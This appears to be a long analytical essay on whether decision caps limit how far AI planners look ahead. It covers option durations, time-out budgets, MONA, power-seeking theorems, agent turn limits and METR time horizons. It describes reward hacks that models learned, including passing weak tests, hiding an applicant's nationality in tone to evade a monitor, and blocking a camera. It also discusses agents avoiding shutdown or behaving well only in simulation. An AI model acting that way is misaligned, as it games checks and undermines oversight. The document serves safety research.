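Designers can also lengthen options deliberately. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* studies how to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within ℓ iterations. It considers *point options*, which start in one particular state and stop in another. When outcomes are certain, each iteration adds one decision to the plan, so the options are designed to keep plans within ℓ decisions.

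The problem is NP-hard even when every outcome is certain, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. The proof converts *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list, into a problem about choosing options.

The approximation algorithm A-MOMI uses the same connection in reverse. For every state, it finds which other states would meet the limit if an option ran from that state straight to the goal. It then uses a standard set-cover method to choose a few starting states whose options together bring every state within the limit, and creates those options. When outcomes are certain, the resulting set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor proportional to log n, where n is the size of the problem. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP. When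 outcomes are random, even a good approximation is hard to find.

Such a design produces long options in a straight corridor of 500 steps. With a limit of ten iterations, single moves are enough for the ten cells nearest the goal. Each option runs from a more distant cell to the goal and covers that cell and the nine behind it, so 49 options cover the rest of the corridor. The longest lasts 491 steps. From the far end, the agent makes nine single moves and then starts this option, for a total of ten decisions and 500 steps. Halving the limit to five would require 99 options, the longest lasting 496 steps, but the agent could still reach the goal from every cell.

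A-MOMI takes more computation than solving the original task, so it is mainly useful for judging other ways of choosing options. But it shows that a cap on decisions can fail to limit how far ahead an agent plans, even if every option stays fixed after the designer builds it.

*Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* proposes a method that learns such options from experience. Training maximises the return minus a penalty for every option the agent has to consider at each decision. If there is only one task and every option is available everywhere, this objective is the same as Harb and colleagues', and the best strategy is a single option that solves the whole task, so the plan contains one decision however long the task is.

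Having several tasks limits this growth. If there are more tasks than options, each option has to be useful for more than one task, so it should stop where the solutions diverge. The experiment used a four-room grid with 20 training goals, two learned options and four single actions. The penalty was 1 for each step and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for each decision. The learned options moved around the rooms in opposite directions and stopped at the entrances. In the best runs, planning for 16 new goals took no more computation with the learned options than with two designed by people. An agent with one narrow job is therefore more likely to develop very long options than one with many different jobs.

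### The closest test of a hard cap

Li and colleagues' agent comes closest to the situation in the lengthening argument. It could carry out up to eight actions per decision, and it received no reward for success if it ran out of decisions before finishing the task. It learned how many actions to carry out only under this limit. On science tasks of medium length, with nine decisions available, it chose eight actions 82.9 per cent of the time.

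The lengthening argument predicts this result, but the main comparisons don't include an agent that learned its run lengths without a limit on decisions, so we don't know how much of the effect came from the limit. Long runs were also not always best. On a sliding-tile puzzle, the most successful fixed length was three actions, because the agent could not correct mistakes partway through a run. Runs also could not grow beyond the maximum length of eight.

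Li and colleagues limited decisions to save computation, and none of the experiments described here tested a hard cap imposed for safety. The claim that options grow longer under such a cap is therefore still a prediction, supported by related evidence. One could test it directly by training the same agent with caps of 5, 10 and 20 decisions and with no cap, then comparing how long its options last. If options doubled in length each time the cap was halved, the cap would not be limiting the agent's reach.

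### What to log

The basic log lists each option run with its duration, which option it was, where it started and why it stopped. The reason for stopping matters because a run that ends with the episode might otherwise have continued, and counting it as complete makes the option look shorter than it is. If options can start other options, the log should cover every level, since higher-level options can grow longer while the lowest-level ones stay the same length.

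An evaluation should report how long each option lasts and how often the planner chooses it. If a planner has a ten-step option and a hundred-step option and uses the long one for a tenth of its decisions, its average decision lasts 19 steps. If it later uses both equally, the average rises to 55 steps, although neither option has changed. The evaluation should also count how often the planner chooses the same option again. In Ammoura and colleagues' test without a charge, options stopped about 17 times per episode but the agent changed to a different option only about seven times, so its behaviour was more persistent than the mean duration suggests.

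The upper tail of an option's duration can grow while the mean stays the same. An option that always lasts 50 steps has the same mean as one that lasts 45 steps in 99 per cent of runs and 545 steps in the rest. An auditor would need 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the long runs. A useful log therefore includes the 95th and 99th percentiles, the longest run and the number of runs for each option. A time-out would set a firm upper limit on how long an option can last.

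To track how option durations change over training, the auditor should measure them repeatedly from the same set of starting states, because an agent that visits new places may have longer runs there even if its options have not changed. Shen and Henderson's switch rates fell early in training and then levelled off, so a single early measurement would have underestimated the final durations. The auditor should keep measuring through any later fine-tuning and after every change to the cap. If durations rise soon after the cap is tightened, the auditor should recalculate the plan's reach before relying on the new cap.

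## Judging what a cap on decisions limits

How far ahead a plan extends matters for safety because some unwanted strategies reduce reward at first and increase it only later. Acquiring resources is the standard example. Suppose the household robot could stop work to collect every spare battery in the house. It would lose 1 unit of reward now, but the batteries would earn it an extra 10 units 400 steps later. The planner chooses this strategy only if the gain falls within its plan and, after discounting, still exceeds the loss.

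The table shows four versions of the planner. Each has a cap of ten decisions and no leaf value.

| Steps per option | Discounting | Reach | Weight of the gain | Discounted gain | Collects the batteries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 50 | 0.999 per step | 500 | 0.67 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.99 per step | 500 | 0.018 | 0.18 | No |
| 50 | 0.99 per decision | 500 | 0.92 | 9.2 | Yes |

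In the last row, the gain arrives after eight decisions, so its weight is 0.99⁸. With fifty-step options and per-step discounting, the robot collects the batteries at any γ above about 0.994. A cap of seven decisions would limit its plans to 350 steps, which is too short to include the gain.

The next table keeps the cap at ten decisions, gives the planner four options to choose from, and changes only how long they last.

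| Steps per option | Plans to compare | Reach | Choices per 1,000 steps | Battery gain within the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 10 | 1,000 | No |
| 50 | 1,048,576 | 500 | 20 | Yes |
| 500 | 1,048,576 | 5,000 | 2 | Yes |

The cap fixes the number of plans. Everything else in the table depends on the options.

### The case for a cap

Limiting the number of plans is still useful. A planner that chooses among eight options at each of five decisions has 8⁵ = 32,768 plans to compare. If each option lasts 20 steps, each plan covers 100 steps. A planner that chose among four single actions at each of those steps would have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences to compare.

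With fewer plans, the planner has fewer chances to find one that scores well for the wrong reason. Suppose that one plan in a million earns a high score only because of a mistake in the reward or the model, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such plan among the 32,768 possible with five decisions is about 3 per cent. With ten decisions there are over a billion plans, and about a thousand of them would benefit from a mistake.

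A small number of plans also makes exhaustive testing possible. At one minute per plan, a simulator could run all 32,768 from one starting state in 23 days. The billion ten-decision plans would take about 2,000 years.

Options can also be easier for people to understand than single actions. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot that plans to reach the stairs and then go down to the first floor. A person can follow and correct that plan much more easily than a list of forces at the robot's joints. Mann and colleagues point out that when there are very many primitive actions, or even infinitely many, planning with a smaller number of options takes less computation. A designer may therefore have good reasons to combine a small option set with a low cap, regardless of how far ahead the planner looks.

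### What the cap leaves open

A decision cap doesn't limit elapsed time. If the robot's primitive step lasts a tenth of a second, ten options of fifty steps each take 50 seconds. If each decision starts a week-long project, ten decisions take ten weeks. The cap also applies to one plan at a time. A robot that makes a new plan whenever it finishes an option can work all day without any plan exceeding a cap of ten decisions.

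Side effects depend on what each option does. An option for crossing the room might knock over a vase every time it runs, and an option for cooking dinner could leave the stove on after a single run. A cap on decisions limits how many options a single plan contains, but one option may be enough to cause serious harm.

A planner with a cap on decisions can still account for delayed gains if its options are long enough to reach them, as with the batteries. Even when options are short, a leaf value or an option's own training may already take those gains into account.

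Longer options also give a person fewer chances to review the robot's choices, unless someone can interrupt an option midway. The robot makes 400 choices before the battery gain arrives if it plans with single actions, eight if it plans with fifty-step options, and one if a single option lasts 400 steps. Suppose a reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the problem at each action, independently of the others. Over 400 reviews, the chance of noticing it at least once is 98 per cent. With eight reviews, the reviewer would need about a 40 per cent chance each time to do as well.

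Whether that is realistic depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer can easily question "collect all the batteries", but would struggle to recognise the same behaviour in 400 motor commands, and few people would read them all. If the option is named "prepare for the afternoon", however, eight reviews may reveal very little. The loss of review points is therefore a strong objection to long options only when their contents are hard to inspect and they lack a clear and accurate description.

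### Whether the options are fixed and vetted

The case for a cap depends on having a small, fixed set of tested options, which many planners lack. The upper levels of HIRO and Director, for example, choose goals for the level below instead of picking from a short list. Suppose the household robot has a single option, "go to a point", which accepts any cell in a 100-by-100 grid. If each destination counts as a separate option, five decisions give 10²⁰ plans.

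The count also assumes that a plan is a fixed list. In an uncertain world, a planner may prepare a different next choice for each way an option could end. If every option can end in two ways, the number of situations to prepare for doubles with each decision, so a five-decision plan contains up to 31 choices. With eight options, there are then up to 8³¹ plans, or about 10²⁸. A planner using single actions would face far more, but this is still far too many to test.

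Choosing among eight options is only part of the search behind a plan. If training found each twenty-step option by trial and error, it chose among as many as 4²⁰ sequences, about a trillion, before the planner existed. Some of the search has moved from planning to training, where a cap on decisions has no effect. A mistake in the training reward can therefore end up inside an option, which the planner may then use in thousands of plans.

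Testing also has gaps. An option may pass every test on its own and still cause harm when it follows another. Moving a box in front of a security camera and taking something from a shelf can each be harmless, but moving the box first hides the removal. Eight options form 64 ordered pairs, so testing every pair is feasible, but each pair may behave differently from different starting states. Klissarov and colleagues mention a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, on which a ready-made door-opening skill might fail. Tests on ordinary doors alone would not show what the robot does after that failure.

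A planner that builds new options while it plans, as Silver and Ciosek's does, creates behaviours that nobody has tested as single options. Ordinary development can have the same result more slowly, because designers who want to reduce option loss have a reason to add options. Going from eight options to sixteen multiplies the number of five-decision plans by 32.

The case against a cap also assumes that options can be long. If every option in a fixed set stops within 20 steps, five decisions cover at most 100 steps. The battery gain is then outside every plan, and the robot makes at least one choice every 20 steps. This weakens most of the objections, but only because of the limit on duration.

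### Rewarding one step at a time

A decision cap limits what a planner considers when it acts. MONA limits what an agent can learn from. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacks*, unwanted strategies whose steps earn a high return only in combination. It trains each step only on

reward for the step + approval,

where *approval* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. In the battery example, ordinary training could credit the later 10 units to the decision to collect the batteries. With MONA, the robot would learn to collect them only if the overseer gave that decision more than 1 unit of approval.

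Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on three tasks, using the same rewards for both in the first two. In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote tests and then code. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the whole problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests. The researchers started the model with instructions to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it but made the task less realistic.

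In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but with ordinary training the model learned to convey it through tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's score was about the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its decisions.

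The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the neural-network results that the original project released. The agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the task properly in 7.7 per cent, while the agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9 per cent.

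These results depend on where the approval comes from. In Camera Dropbox it came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced that policy with classifiers that learned to predict proper behaviour and cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

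A planner capped at one decision can look much like MONA, because it adds the reward during one option to a leaf value, as MONA adds the reward for one step to an approval score. But a leaf value usually comes from observed rewards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the expected future return under the best policy, an agent trained with MONA becomes optimal for the original long-term task, including any reward hacks that task allows. When they based approval in the loan task on a frozen model's decisions, the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. Capping a planner at one decision therefore gives none of MONA's protection if the leaf value comes from ordinary training.

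#### Making one step longer

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the environment returns a reward or a response that the agent could react to. By this definition, a fifty-step option that checks its sensors at every primitive step contains fifty steps, although the planner counts one decision. If designers train the whole option as one step, MONA no longer prevents a later reward within the option from reinforcing an earlier action.

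In Camera Dropbox, an option long enough to block the camera and push in both boxes would earn both rewards in one step. In the battery example, fifty-step options would still separate the cost from the gain, because the gain arrives eight decisions later. But an option that covered both would have a total reward of −1 + 10 = 9, so training would favour it even without approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. In their programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer.

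The researchers also varied the number of steps over which training could assign credit. In Camera Dropbox, agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. But when the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A designer with an unreliable overseer may therefore have to choose between a horizon too short to be useful and one that leaves more room for hacks, although even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating.

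A short training horizon also provides no firm guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step problem in which optimising one step ahead earns an agent 91 and optimising two steps ahead earns it −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. An agent can also stumble into a hack longer than its horizon if the first part happens to earn reward early. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for long hacks, which seems reasonable because the agent would need to be lucky at the start.

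David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Filan (2025) that designers should choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't reverse. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. Lindner expects longer steps to allow better strategies, but a model has many more ways to mislead an overseer in ten steps than in one, and more opportunity to reach situations that people don't understand.

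Filan objected that an overseer may correctly predict that a step will lead to a good-looking result without realising how. For example, an agent might set up a company or a computer program to pursue some target, and the overseer might approve because it will probably succeed, without ever learning that it will do so by harmful means. Lindner agreed that such approval brings the outcome reward back into training and had no general solution. The objection applies especially well to long options, because one with a reassuring name and a good record of reaching its goal presents the same problem.

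### How power-seeking depends on the discount

The batteries would help the robot with many different goals, not only the one it has now. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power in roughly this way. The power of a state s is

((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best return available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

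A small example shows how the discount can affect an agent's willingness to be switched off. Suppose the robot can switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms. It must leave the corridor at once but can stay in any room for ever. Each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The probability that switching off is the best choice is then

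1/2 − γ/4.

At γ = 0, the robot compares only the off state with the corridor, so switching off is the better choice half the time. As γ approaches 1, it compares the off state with the best of three rooms, so switching off is the better choice only a quarter of the time.

Longer options have much the same effect as a higher γ. Suppose a planner with γ = 0.99 and no leaf value can make only one decision. Switching off looks best half the time if that decision covers one step, but about 26 per cent of the time if it covers fifty steps, which is enough to reach a room and stay there for a while.

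Turner and colleagues proved some of their results for every discount factor, but these apply only if the futures available after one action include an exact copy of those available after the other. The robot example doesn't meet this condition, because the robot can remain off from the first step but can't remain in the corridor. Another theorem, which covers many more environments, implies that for most reward functions the best policy tends to avoid shutdown when there are several other states the agent could stay in. They proved this theorem only for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1.

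"Most" here means that, for any reward function, the result holds for at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states, not counting ties. Designers don't pick one of these versions at random, and they usually try to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular robot will resist shutdown. It also describes optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but practical planners, with or without a cap, are rarely optimal.

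One conjecture is that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount factor γ is close to 1. A low γ may not remove this tendency. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), short-sighted optimal policies might accumulate power that is useful in the short term, while far-sighted ones might accumulate power that lasts.

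For a planner with options, the discounting rule therefore deserves at least as much attention as the cap. With fifty-step options, a γ of 0.99 per decision corresponds to about 0.9998 per step, much closer to the range that Turner and colleagues' conjecture covers. An average-reward planner like Wan and colleagues' has the same objective as the agents in the shutdown theorem. A low decision cap would change how either planner searches for a good policy, but not which policies rank highest under its objective.

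### Regulating planners by time horizon

Cohen and colleagues want to restrict what they call *long-term planning agents*. Their definition, which the podcast host Kraus read out in an interview with Cohen, covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The horizon here is a length of time rather than a number of decisions, so a ten-decision planner would probably fall outside the definition if its options last a few seconds, but could fall within it if they last several weeks.

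The words "designed to" also matter for a planner with options. Its top level may consider only ten decisions, but its designers may have trained its leaf value on years of reward, or trained its options to reach distant goals. A regulator who looked only at the top level could conclude that the system plans for the short term when its designers built it to plan for the long term.

Cohen told Kraus that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the central example of what the definition covers. The definition also includes planners that would be harmless or very beneficial, so meeting it doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Cohen worries that nobody knows how to build a long-term planner that could escape human control but wouldn't. The proposed ban would therefore apply only above a certain level of capability, and the law would need measurable proxies for that level.

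Testing can't easily replace such a rule. Testers would have to find out whether a system might escape human control without giving it the chance to do so, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI explains in its summary of Cohen and colleagues' proposal. Testing in simulation avoids the danger, but Cohen thinks it works only until an agent recognises the simulation and behaves well because of it. Good behaviour under a decision cap is similarly weak evidence if developers later raise the cap or lengthen the options, because the planner may then find strategies that were too long for its earlier plans.

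Cohen has also proposed a design, *Boxed Myopic AI*, that limits the horizon without counting decisions. The agent works with a person in a sealed room, and its reward covers only the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent therefore can't earn reward from any effect its words have on the outside world.

The same idea would work on the battery strategy. If the robot's episode ended permanently at step 300, a gain at step 400 would not count, whether the robot needed eight decisions to get there or 400. Training would have to treat the end of the episode as final, because a value estimate carried past the end would include the gain. Cohen acknowledged that the design would be inconvenient for some uses, because an agent shut in a room could not interact with the economy at high frequency.

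## Setting a limit that holds in primitive steps

A decision cap leaves a plan's reach open because it doesn't limit how long each option lasts. To close that gap, a designer can give every option a time-out and let the planner consider only plans whose time-outs add up to at most T primitive steps:

m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N ≤ T,

where mᵢ is the time-out of the plan's i-th option. No plan can then extend past step T, even if training makes the options slower. The planner can check the sum before it simulates anything. The program that runs the options should do the counting, because further training can change an option's own stopping rule.

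This sum doesn't include foresight from a leaf value or from an option's own training. A limit that covers everything that can affect the planner's choice requires further measures, each with drawbacks.

### What time-outs cost

Suppose an option stops with probability 0.02 after every step, so it lasts 50 steps on average. A time-out of m steps cuts short a fraction 0.98ᵐ of its runs and lowers its mean duration to (1 − 0.98ᵐ)/0.02. The table shows the effect on plans with T = 500.

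| Time-out | Runs cut short | Mean duration | Options that fit in the budget | Mean reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 32 | 10 | 318 |
| 100 | 13% | 43 | 5 | 217 |
| 150 | 5% | 48 | 3 | 143 |
| 250 | 0.6% | 50 | 2 | 99 |

Early time-outs interrupt more than a third of runs, while late ones let nearly every run finish but leave the typical plan covering only a fifth of the steps allowed. Options with predictable durations avoid most of this problem. If an option always takes between 48 and 52 steps, a 52-step time-out never interrupts it, and nine such options fit within the limit.

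Alternatively, the whole plan can share one countdown from T, with no separate time-outs. A plan of ten random options would then run out of steps a little under half the time, and this would affect only the options at the end. But this planner is harder to build because it would need the distribution of each option's duration, which standard option models don't give separately, and its value estimates would have to depend on the remaining steps as well as the state.

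A robot loses less when a time-out cuts off a skilled behaviour if it can resume that behaviour. Sutton and colleagues think it natural for an option that depends only on the current state to be available wherever it might continue. If a time-out stops such an option in the middle of a room, the planner needs only one more decision to restart it from there. But if a time-out stops an option that has to stir a sauce for 60 steps, restarting it sets the count back to zero.

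The robot may also stop where no option can start, for example halfway to the table with a full pan. The designer then needs a short closing routine, such as putting the pan down, whose steps count toward the time-out. With a 50-step time-out and an eight-step routine, the skill itself can run for at most 42 steps.

#### Why a time-out needs a memory

A time-out makes an option depend on its own history, because the current state doesn't show how long the option has run. Sutton and colleagues call such options *semi-Markov*.

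A time-out makes an option's model harder to learn. If an option depends only on the current state, every state it passes through is also a valid starting point, so a 50-step run provides up to 50 examples of what the option does. With a time-out, the option also depends on how long it has been running, which makes it semi-Markov, so a state reached after 20 steps can't be treated as a fresh start. For learning models of semi-Markov options, Sutton and colleagues found no general method except to run each option to its end many times from each state. In their four-room grid, a method that learned from every step built accurate models of the hallway options significantly faster than methods that waited for each option to stop.

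A designer can recover the faster method by adding the number of remaining steps to the state, but with a 50-step time-out, each location becomes up to 50 separate states.

### One budget for nested options

If every level of a nested plan starts its own count from zero, time-outs at the bottom do little to limit the top. The household robot's nested plan can still cover 5,000 steps without breaking any 50-step time-out. To prevent this, each option should pass its remaining steps down to the options it starts:

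child's limit = min(child's time-out, parent's remaining steps).

Suppose the option "tidy the kitchen" has a time-out of 120 steps and starts the option "open the door" after 100. "Open the door" can normally run for 50 steps, but here it has only 20. Each step it takes counts against both limits, but only once towards the plan's total. An option that starts late in its parent's run is more likely to end early, so the parent should check that enough steps remain before starting it.

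The same rule works for a planner that builds new options as it plans. When it joins a 60-step option to a 30-step one, the new option gets a time-out of 90 steps, and the planner discards any combination whose time-out exceeds T. Silver and Ciosek's algorithm can double the reach of its models at every iteration. A limit of 500 steps would stop this growth by the tenth iteration, and after that the algorithm could improve the plan but not lengthen it.

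### The discount and the leaf value

The designer should also discount every primitive step, so that the planner can't give distant rewards more weight by combining options into fewer decisions. This weakens performance on distant goals, and Ahn and colleagues' maze results suggest that raising the per-step γ may not make up for the loss.

Removing the leaf value makes T the end of the planner's own foresight. It also removes useful warnings. A plan that leaves the robot at the top of the stairs with a nearly flat battery can score the same as one that ends at the charger. A compromise is a leaf value that counts only the next h steps, which the designer can define one step at a time:

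V₀(s) = 0 and V_h(s) = E[r + γV_{h−1}(s′)].

The planner then looks at most T + h steps ahead. The agent has to learn a separate estimate for each number of remaining steps, up to h. Training must also treat the end of those steps as final.

An option's policy needs the same treatment. If its training episodes truly end at the time-out, and the policy can observe how many steps remain, training does not favor actions that lead to rewards after that point. The option may then leave the agent badly placed for the next one, for example at a doorway but facing the wrong way.

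### Letting the agent interrupt an option

A planner that commits to a fifty-step option may find after ten steps that another option has become better. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that switching in such cases never lowers the value of the agent's behaviour. Let V(s) be the value of choosing a new option in state s under the agent's present policy, and let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o. The agent may interrupt o whenever

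Q(s, o) < V(s).

The new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and strictly better in any state from which the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption. The theorem also covers options with time-outs, for which Q depends on the option's history as well as the state.

To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only its current option and then returns to its old policy. Interrupting replaces an expected return of Q with a higher one, and not interrupting changes nothing, so allowing the interruption can't reduce the expected return. The same argument then applies to each later option.

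The proof uses the true values of the old policy, so an agent with poor estimates may interrupt a good option for a worse one. The theorem also doesn't cover stops for other reasons. A time-out can end an option that was worth continuing, and a person who stops the robot may reduce its expected reward for good reason.

#### Two experiments

Sutton and colleagues tested interruption on a navigation task in a continuous two-dimensional space. The agent could move 0.01 units in any direction at each step and had to reach a goal as quickly as possible. It planned with seven options instead of these small moves. Each option moved the agent straight toward a landmark and could be started anywhere within a certain distance of it.

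The best route that visited every chosen landmark took 600 steps. When the agent could switch to the next landmark before reaching the current one, it cut the corners and took 474 steps. The best route with single moves took 425, so switching early removed about 70 per cent of the extra steps. This needed little extra computation because the agent already had the values to compare.

The other task was to move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought it to rest at position 1, and another could take over from any point beyond 0.5 and bring it to rest at position 2. Without interruption, the mass had to brake almost to a stop halfway, and the trip took over 200 steps. With interruption, it took 121.

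#### More choices, but the same horizon

Interruption lets the agent choose at more points, but it doesn't shorten the horizon over which it evaluates plans. In the navigation task, the agent used values for the entire trip to the goal both to compare options and to decide when to switch.

In the extreme case, an agent can reconsider at every step and never follow any option for more than one step. Sutton and colleagues point out that the long options still matter, because the agent used them to calculate its values. Suppose a planner looks ten decisions ahead and evaluates a fifty-step option at each one. Its reach is 500 steps, but an auditor who timed only the executed options would record one step for each and calculate a reach of ten.

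Interruption can only shorten a run, so it is compatible with a time-out budget. It is also a convenient point for human review, provided the reviewer can stop the option regardless of the agent's value estimates.

### A budget in numbers

The household robot's battery strategy gives up 1 unit of reward now and earns 10 units 400 steps later. Suppose the robot's designers want no reward more than 350 steps away to influence a choice. They keep the ten-decision cap to limit the search, and divide the 350 steps into 300 for the plan and 50 for a shortened leaf value.

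Dividing 300 steps equally would give each option a time-out of 30, too short for a room crossing that takes about 50. The designers therefore set the time-outs from logged durations. If 99 per cent of crossings finish within 60 steps, a 60-step time-out cuts off one in a hundred. One plan that uses the full budget is:

| Option | Time-out | Uses | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room | 60 | 2 | 120 |
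| Pick up or put down an object | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Look around | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Total | | 10 | 300 |

If "clear the table" includes the four pick-up and put-down options, it times out after 120 steps, which its child options share. The robot can cross at most five rooms in a single plan, although the decision cap alone would allow ten crossings.

The designers discount every step at γ = 0.99 and treat each option's time-out as a terminal state during training. At this γ, discounting alone would make the battery strategy unattractive if the gain were 10, but not if it were 100. The step limit rules out the strategy in both cases.

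Replanning after every option doesn't weaken the limit, because the battery gain always comes 400 steps after the loss it requires. But the limit would not prevent a strategy of smaller stages that each produce a net gain within 350 steps.

### What a turn limit counts

Language-model agents have a similar problem, because one choice can start a long job or another agent. Such an agent works in a loop in which the model produces text and may request *tool calls*, such as running a command or editing a file. Other software carries out the calls and returns the results, and the model continues.

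Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents around its Claude models, defines a *turn* as one pass through this loop. The max_turns setting counts each turn with tool calls, plus one for the final text reply. In Anthropic's example, an agent runs some failing tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in the fourth. The agent makes five tool calls in four turns because one turn can include several calls. A limit of two turns would have stopped it before it edited anything.

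The turn limit therefore doesn't restrict how many tool calls the model makes or how long they run. A command that takes ten seconds and one that takes ten hours both fit in one turn. If the developer sets no limit, the loop continues until the model finishes.

An agent can also start *sub-agents*, which Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes as separate agent instances that handle parts of a task, in parallel if needed. The loop documentation includes sub-agents in the SDK's spending cap but has no equivalent rule for the turn limit. Because sub-agents are separate instances, a developer should assume that their turns don't count towards the main agent's limit. A developer can test this by giving the main agent a limit of three turns, having it start a sub-agent on a job that needs ten, and checking whether the job finishes.

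If each agent's turns are counted separately, the total can grow as it does with nested options. Suppose a main agent has ten turns and uses the last for its reply. In each of the other nine, it starts three sub-agents that take 20 turns each. The system then takes 10 + 9 × 3 × 20 = 550 turns.

The count can also restart during a session. If an application sends a message while the agent is working and the message is still waiting when the agent reaches its limit, the SDK starts a new count for it but carries over the spending total.

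The spending cap comes closer to a shared budget. Once the agents reach it, the SDK starts no new sub-agents and stops those running in the background. But it can calculate a response's cost only after the response arrives, so the agents may overshoot. If a response costs at most 50 cents and four sub-agents can each spend another 50 cents before they stop, spending under a $10 cap can reach $12.50. The cap also counts only the cost of using the model, not of the computers it controls, so a ten-hour job that the agent starts with one command may add only a few cents.

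### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or a user interrupts it. The study calls this whole period a turn, but it may include dozens of turns as the SDK defines them, so the study's turn length can't be multiplied by an SDK turn count.

The median period was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand periods grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday projects to narrower work tasks may explain the decline. The earlier growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it depended on users' trust and choice of tasks as well as on the models' abilities.

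These figures cover only interactive sessions, and some runs last much longer. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Rodriguez recounts Anthropic's report from late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours while building a messaging app. That is more than 40 times the 45-minute figure.

Elapsed time can also understate agents' work. Three sub-agents that run side by side for 15 minutes do 45 minutes of work between them. Anthropic notes that sub-agents and faster models both shorten the measured periods, so shorter periods don't necessarily mean agents are doing less on their own.

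New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of work periods compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether a person can step in. To step in during a fifty-minute job, a person must be able to stop the job itself, not just refuse the next turn.

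### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure called the 50 per cent time horizon, which is easy to mistake for planning depth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. METR tests each model on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length.

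METR says its time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, however long the whole set takes.

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the newsletter *Faster, Please!* gave the model's horizon as roughly 16 hours, the point above which METR considered its tasks unreliable. Estimates below that point were already very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few long tasks have measured human times. When METR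 (2026) expanded its collection in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly at some tasks but were weaker where success depended on judgment. METR's staff judged that none of the model-designed evaluations were useful.

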